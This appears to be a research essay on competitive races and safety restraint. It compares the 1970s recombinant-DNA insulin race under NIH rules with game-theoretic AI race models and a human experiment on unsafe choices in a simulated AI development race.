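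It is debatable whether Gilbert was complying with the rules or escaping them. The Crimson wrote that he could do the experiment only in Britain because regulations there were less strict. Gilbert says he went because he could use a P4 laboratory there, and the precautions he describes support his account. The Crimson's explanation better fits Ullrich's trip to France that summer. Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, writes that Lilly arranged for Ullrich to work with human genes there because the containment rules were slightly looser. His materials were also contaminated on the way, and he failed too.

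### Genentech: a route around the rule

Boyer and Robert Swanson, a venture capitalist, had founded Genentech shortly before NIH issued its guidelines. The company's partners at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles built the insulin gene from chemicals instead of extracting it from human cells. This had recently seemed impractical, because an earlier team had needed nine years and 24 postdoctoral researchers to make one artificial gene. Keiichi Itakura of City of Hope reduced the time to weeks.

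According to Stern, the NIH rules did not cover cloning with synthetic DNA, so Genentech could do its cloning in a leased warehouse with minimal precautions. Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin* says only that Harvard faced more extensive legal restrictions. Either way, Genentech did not need a P4 laboratory. Its team made insulin's two chains in separate bacteria and joined them on 24 August 1978. The company announced the result on 6 September.

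Genentech wanted a product, and a synthetic gene was enough for that, so avoiding the rules does not seem to have been its main reason for choosing synthetic DNA. The university groups also wanted to study how cells control natural genes, which they could not do with an artificial copy. Regulating synthetic DNA more lightly also made some sense as a safety policy. Berg and colleagues had worried that animal DNA might contain sequences resembling those of tumour viruses, but chemists who build a gene piece by piece know what is in it, so Genentech's way around the restriction probably also avoided part of the danger.

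The exemption may not have decided the race. Stern concludes that Ullrich would have finished after Genentech even if his work in France had succeeded. Gilbert might have finished at about the same time as Genentech, but his method was much further from commercial production.

### Why most laboratories complied

A funder that can punish breaches can make restraint worthwhile even for a scientist who does not trust competitors. In the prisoner's dilemma from the opening section, a player always gains 1 by breaking restraint. If the funder detects a breach with probability *q* and imposes a penalty of *s*, complying is better whenever *qs* exceeds 1. The penalty must therefore be greater than 2 if the funder detects half of all breaches, and greater than 10 if it detects one in ten.

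NIH's record was weaker than this suggests. Its office for recombinant DNA research was badly understaffed and learned of the UCSF breach from a journalist. UCSF received no formal penalty. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, however, lost the use of his grants for recombinant DNA research for five months during an inquiry into missing paperwork. The inquiry concluded that his laboratory practices had complied with the rules. NIH did not punish a serious breach until after the insulin race. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without proper permission. He resigned as department head and lost several grants.

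Cook-Deegan gives two other reasons for compliance. Scientists at first took the danger seriously, and they soon understood that a breach could destroy public trust and threaten the whole field. By March 1977 Congress was considering two bills to regulate the research, and fourteen more followed over the next few years. One laboratory's misconduct could bring stricter rules for every laboratory, so scientists had reason to watch one another, but a laboratory that had broken the rules also had reason to keep quiet. Cook-Deegan thinks news of UCSF's breach in the spring of 1977 might have led to a harsher law.

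It probably also helped that the pause covered only two kinds of experiment and came with a call for an international meeting early the following year to review it. Meanwhile, scientists could improve related methods, such as DNA sequencing. Few people had yet mastered the technique, and many of them knew one another, so a breach was harder to hide than it would be in a large industry.

Scientists must publish to get credit for a discovery, so competitors could also see how quickly UCSF had worked, but not which plasmid it had used. The fullest account of the work emerged only through a lawsuit 18 years later. AI developers' training methods are similarly hidden from rivals. AI developers also depend mainly on investors and customers for money, so no public funder has the power over them that NIH had over university laboratories.

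### A danger that proved small

The feared harms did not materialise, so the episode offers limited evidence about restraint. Scientists never had to give up a large reward for many years because of a proven danger. Data available in May 1977 indicated that pBR322, in weakened bacteria, was among the safest systems then in use, so UCSF's forbidden experiment was safer than the permitted one that replaced it. Regulators around the world steadily relaxed their rules as they gained experience, according to Johnson's 1983 paper on human insulin in *Science*.

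Cook-Deegan suspects that the scientists would have broken heavier or less flexible rules more often. He compares the pause to racing drivers holding their positions for a few laps under a caution flag, which is much easier than accepting a permanent limit on their engines. A proven danger might also have made scientists more willing to comply, since their own staff would have been the first people exposed.

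The scientists who deferred experiments in 1974 did not know that the risk was small, so their restraint still deserves some credit. But they deferred the experiments before much money was at stake. When the UCSF team broke the rules, companies were ready to pay for the result, and the judge in the patent case thought commercial interests drove the team's continued use of the forbidden material.

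### How far each group kept to the rules

Before the pause began, Berg and colleagues publicly stated the conditions for ending it. The conditions left a lot to judgement, since "better evaluated" has no fixed meaning, but no single competitor decided whether they had been met. Scientists discussed the question together at Asilomar, and NIH then openly replaced the pause with written rules.

The condition UCSF had to meet was much clearer. NIH had to certify a plasmid before researchers could use it, and it had not certified pBR322 when Ullrich did. The team did not ask for an exception or formally report the breach, and concealed it in its published paper. Gilbert's group followed the rule on human genes, which put it at a considerable disadvantage. Genentech could clone its synthetic gene without waiting to meet any condition, although Boyer, its co-founder, had signed the letter that led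 to the rules.

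## Race models and a laboratory experiment

In 1977, the UCSF team broke a safety rule while racing two other groups, but nobody can test whether it would have waited for approval without them. The effect of rivals is similarly hard to isolate in the AI cases, because the companies were also responding to customers, governments and their own security failures. Researchers can use a mathematical model to change one feature of a race while keeping the rest fixed, or an experiment to watch many pairs of people compete in the same race, though both methods replace companies with something much simpler.

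### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability level minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

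A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two such teams know that their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score 0.4. The laggard could then choose 0.1, score 0.5 and win with a 10% chance of success, which is better for it than losing and getting nothing. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety level to about 0.3 or less, so that it scores at least the 0.6 the laggard could reach by taking no precautions. At 0.3, the leader wins and the chance of disaster is 0.7.

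The same reasoning works for any two teams. Let *s* be the leader's safety and Δ the gap in capability. To overtake, the laggard must set its safety just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it accepts second place, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It has no reason to overtake when

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

If *e* is 0.5 instead of 1, the leader in the example can adopt a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 0.4. Teams are therefore safer when they care less about who wins, and they are also safer when the gap between them is larger.

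*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that teams don't take more care as the possible disaster grows if it would hit every competitor and being first brings a large advantage. For example, a developer may believe that if it waits, its rival will deploy an equally risky system. It then expects the same chance of disaster either way, so its choice can depend on the advantage of being first but not on the size of the disaster. The size matters again if the rival might also wait or would build a safer system.

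### Is it safer to know a rival's strength?

Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability, even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Each capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. A large *μ* means that skill matters more and skipping precautions gains less. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
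|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safest in every row when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When teams know their own capabilities, also knowing their rivals' increases the danger in the first row but reduces it in the second, where the teams are less hostile.

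These results assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. In their model of two states, the chance of winning rises with the size of the lead, at a rate set by a number *m* that they call decisiveness:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × lead))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. The side with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50.

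When capabilities are public knowledge, states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut their precautions sharply if they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when *m* is high, above about 6 in the example they plot.

Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology builds on an existing one, as most frontier models do. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all launched models within weeks of one another in the autumn of 2026, so a short lead evidently did not settle the commercial contest.

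Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States wrongly thought it was far behind and built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But most countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have not tried to catch up. These examples make the model easier to understand but don't test it, because the fear of retaliation also keeps countries from building nuclear weapons.

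Later models also differ on whether a large gap is safe. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Stafford and others found in an earlier model that a larger gap raises the risk when rivals are very hostile and lowers it when they are not. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which analyses when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe, gives half of the explanation, which is that a moderately hostile or weak laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

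The models concern knowledge of *capabilities*, so they are not a reason to keep safety practices secret. The evaluators at Anthropic are meant to tell rivals whether the company is taking precautions. OpenAI's plan to publish perplexity figures is closer to what the models describe, because rivals could see from them how near they are. If a short lead is decisive, that could make the race more dangerous, even though OpenAI offered the figures as a way to coordinate limits.

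### When regulation helps

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, studied a race with many rounds. In each round, a developer either pays for precautions or skips them and moves faster. Every round brings some revenue, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A developer that skips precautions may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings, and the chance of this grows with the share of rounds in which it skips them. Some developers always take precautions, some never do, and others start by taking them and then copy their opponent's last move. Over time, developers imitate whichever strategy earns more.

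In a short race the prize outweighs the revenue. Suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, and let *r* be the chance of a setback for one that is always unsafe. Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe developers also share it, and reach it 1.5 times as fast, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − *r*. Both are therefore better off safe if

1 > 1.5(1 − *r*), which means *r* > 0.33

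But safe behaviour spreads only at a much higher risk. A safe developer wins half the prize against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one, for a total of 1/2. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one, for a total of 3/2, which speed and setbacks multiply by 1.5(1 − *r*). Safety earns more only if

1/2 > 3/2 × 1.5(1 − *r*), which means *r* > 0.78

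| Chance of setback | What developers come to do | What would earn them more on average | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.78 | Play safe | Playing safe | Little, as they are already careful |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Play unsafe | Playing safe | Helps |
| Below 0.33 | Play unsafe | Playing unsafe | Harms, by slowing progress |

With more than two developers in a short race, the middle range grows and the top range disappears, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them will cut corners and win.

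In a long race, revenue matters more than the distant prize, and careful strategies usually prevail. Regulation can then do harm if setbacks are unlikely, because developers may stay careful for fear of being caught, even though they would earn more on average by taking risks. Han and colleagues conclude that weaker monitoring would raise welfare in that situation.

They measure welfare as the developers' average payoff. They also checked what happens when a setback hurts the other racers, but they still left out the welfare of people outside the race. The finding that regulation can be harmful therefore has little bearing on an AI model that mainly endangers the public. The middle range is more relevant to AI policy, because even the developers would gain there from rules that bound them all.

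The model also covers conditional commitments, such as copying a rival's last move. In a short race, copying is no better at spreading safety than always playing safe, because the careful developer falls behind in the first round and never catches up. In a long race, copying works better than always playing safe if regulators rarely catch unsafe developers. A promise to match a rival's conduct may therefore work well over years of ordinary competition but fail when a race is close to ending.

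### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this race for money. They recruited 471 participants on Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. They offered each participant £2 for about 20 minutes' work and a bonus of up to £5.

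Each participant played a company racing against one opponent. In every round, the two players each chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw each other's choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each player earned 2p for the round if both chose Safe and 4p if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 4.8p and the safe one 1.2p. The player who had moved further by the end won £2, or they split it if they tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

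Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and that player then lost everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in four of eight rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Expected earnings each if both always play Safe | If both always play Unsafe | Unsafe choices from round 2 on |
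|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | £1.18 | £1.22 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | £1.18 | £0.54 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | £1.18 | £0.14 | 56% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted fewer unsafe choices at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They also expected participants' taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not. They added the 10% version afterwards.

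Strikingly, people took as many risks at 90% as at 60%. If players had to choose one action for the whole race, both versions would be assurance games, like the one in the opening section. Safe would be the better choice at 60% only if the chance that the opponent would play Safe were above about 68%, while at 90% a chance of about 3% would be enough. But players could change course every round, which makes some unsafe choices sensible even at 90%. Against an opponent who always plays Safe, a single unsafe choice in nine rounds wins the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback.

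### Following the opponent and falling behind

The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. The odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen Unsafe as after a safe choice, controlling for the participant's own last move and position in the race. A participant with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after an opponent's safe choice would have about a 70% chance after an unsafe one. Participants who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to do so later.

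The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han chart unsafe choices by race position but give no overall rates for participants who were ahead and behind. In their fullest analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when they excluded first-round choices. When participants had themselves just chosen Unsafe, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again.

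One possible reason for these mixed results is that unsafe choices move a player forward, so people inclined to take risks tend to be ahead. That could hide a real tendency to take risks after falling behind, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

To explain these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han built a population model with four strategies:

- Always Safe
- Always Unsafe
- Conditionally Safe, which starts with Safe and then copies the opponent's last move
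- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the opponent's last move

When players in the model strongly favour the strategies that earn most, Always Unsafe dominates at a maximum risk of 10%, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60% and Conditionally Safe at 90%. But the model matches the experiment best when players respond only weakly to earnings and often switch strategy at random. A population spread evenly over the four strategies would choose Unsafe half the time, close to the observed 56% to 64%, so the fit is only modest support for the model. It also doesn't show how many participants used each strategy, since Fernández Domingos and Han did not fit strategies to individuals.

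### What the experimenters controlled

Fernández Domingos and Han paired participants at random but did not randomly assign them to risk levels. They ran the 60% version in June and July 2024, the 90% version in August and October, and the 10% version in November 2024 and July 2025. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69% of those analysed at 10%, 23% at 60% and 43% at 90%. When the analysis controls for nationality, age, sex and risk preference, the differences between risk levels are no longer statistically significant. The higher rate of unsafe choices at 10% may therefore be partly due to who took part.

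The experiment did not randomise the opponent's moves or the size of a lead. The two players in a pair influence each other from the first round, so an unsafe move may be a reply to an earlier one. When Fernández Domingos and Han ran a second analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the link with the opponent's last move weakened. For a participant who had just played Safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.3 times as high if the opponent had just made an unsafe move, compared with 1.9 times in the similar main analysis. The weaker result narrowly missed significance. They accept that these are associations they had not planned to test.

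Players were paired at random, and an opponent's first move can't be a response to the player's own choices. Comparing second-round choices after a safe opening with those after an unsafe one would therefore isolate the effect of a rival's conduct, but the published regressions combine the second round with all the later ones.

### Adding promises and threats

Participants in this race could not talk to each other. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) describes an experiment in which 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and some could chat before or during the game. Most played against an AI chatbot and some against another person. Participants generally kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats to punish only about half the time.

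This matters for fallback plans, which deter a rival only if the rival expects the developer to carry them out. In the monthly version of the prisoner's dilemma used for the test ban, restraint was worth 36 over a year, and breaking out was worth 18 if the other side responded after two months. Breaking out is worth 48 if the other side never responds, so if there is only a 50% chance of a response, its expected value rises to (18 + 48)/2 = 33, slightly less than the value of restraint.

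Anwar and Georgalos also found that participants tended to match a human partner's choices but to cooperate unconditionally with the chatbot, which rarely broke cooperation first. The evidence on promises may therefore overstate how trustworthy human rivals are, since much of it comes from people facing an unusually reliable partner.

Rivals can also make a promise easier to keep by offering something in return. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer, because each side loses something if it breaks down.

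### How far the results apply to companies

We can't use the percentages in the 2026 experiment to predict how often AI companies will cut corners. A setback cost participants a few pounds at most, so they may have taken more risks with a small bonus than a board would with a company. On the other hand, no investors or staff were pressing them to win. Companies also decide through committees, lawyers and safety teams. These may catch a rash decision, but they may also give way to commercial pressure, as Google's review of Bard showed.

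The experiment left out much of what restrained developers in the real cases. Participants were anonymous, made no public promises and had no regulator, customers or courts to answer to. They could not decline to race. They also saw exactly what their opponent had just done, whereas AI developers often cannot tell how careful a rival has been. A company that only suspects a rival of cutting corners might respond less strongly than the participants did, or it might assume the worst and respond more strongly.

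The most important difference is that losers in the experiment faced no risk of a setback. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player in the population model can do well by staying half a step behind an unsafe opponent, who then bears all of that risk. A developer might benefit in this way if a rival's chatbot embarrassed its maker, but not if a rival's model caused a catastrophe that harmed everyone.

The tendency to copy an opponent is more likely to carry over to AI developers than the size of any effect. Fernández Domingos and Han note that many people also used such strategies in earlier experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the tendency doesn't depend on the details of their race. Copying works in both directions, since participants were also more likely to play Safe after an opponent had done so. But in the game they could see a safe choice at once and answer it seconds later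 at a cost of a few pence.
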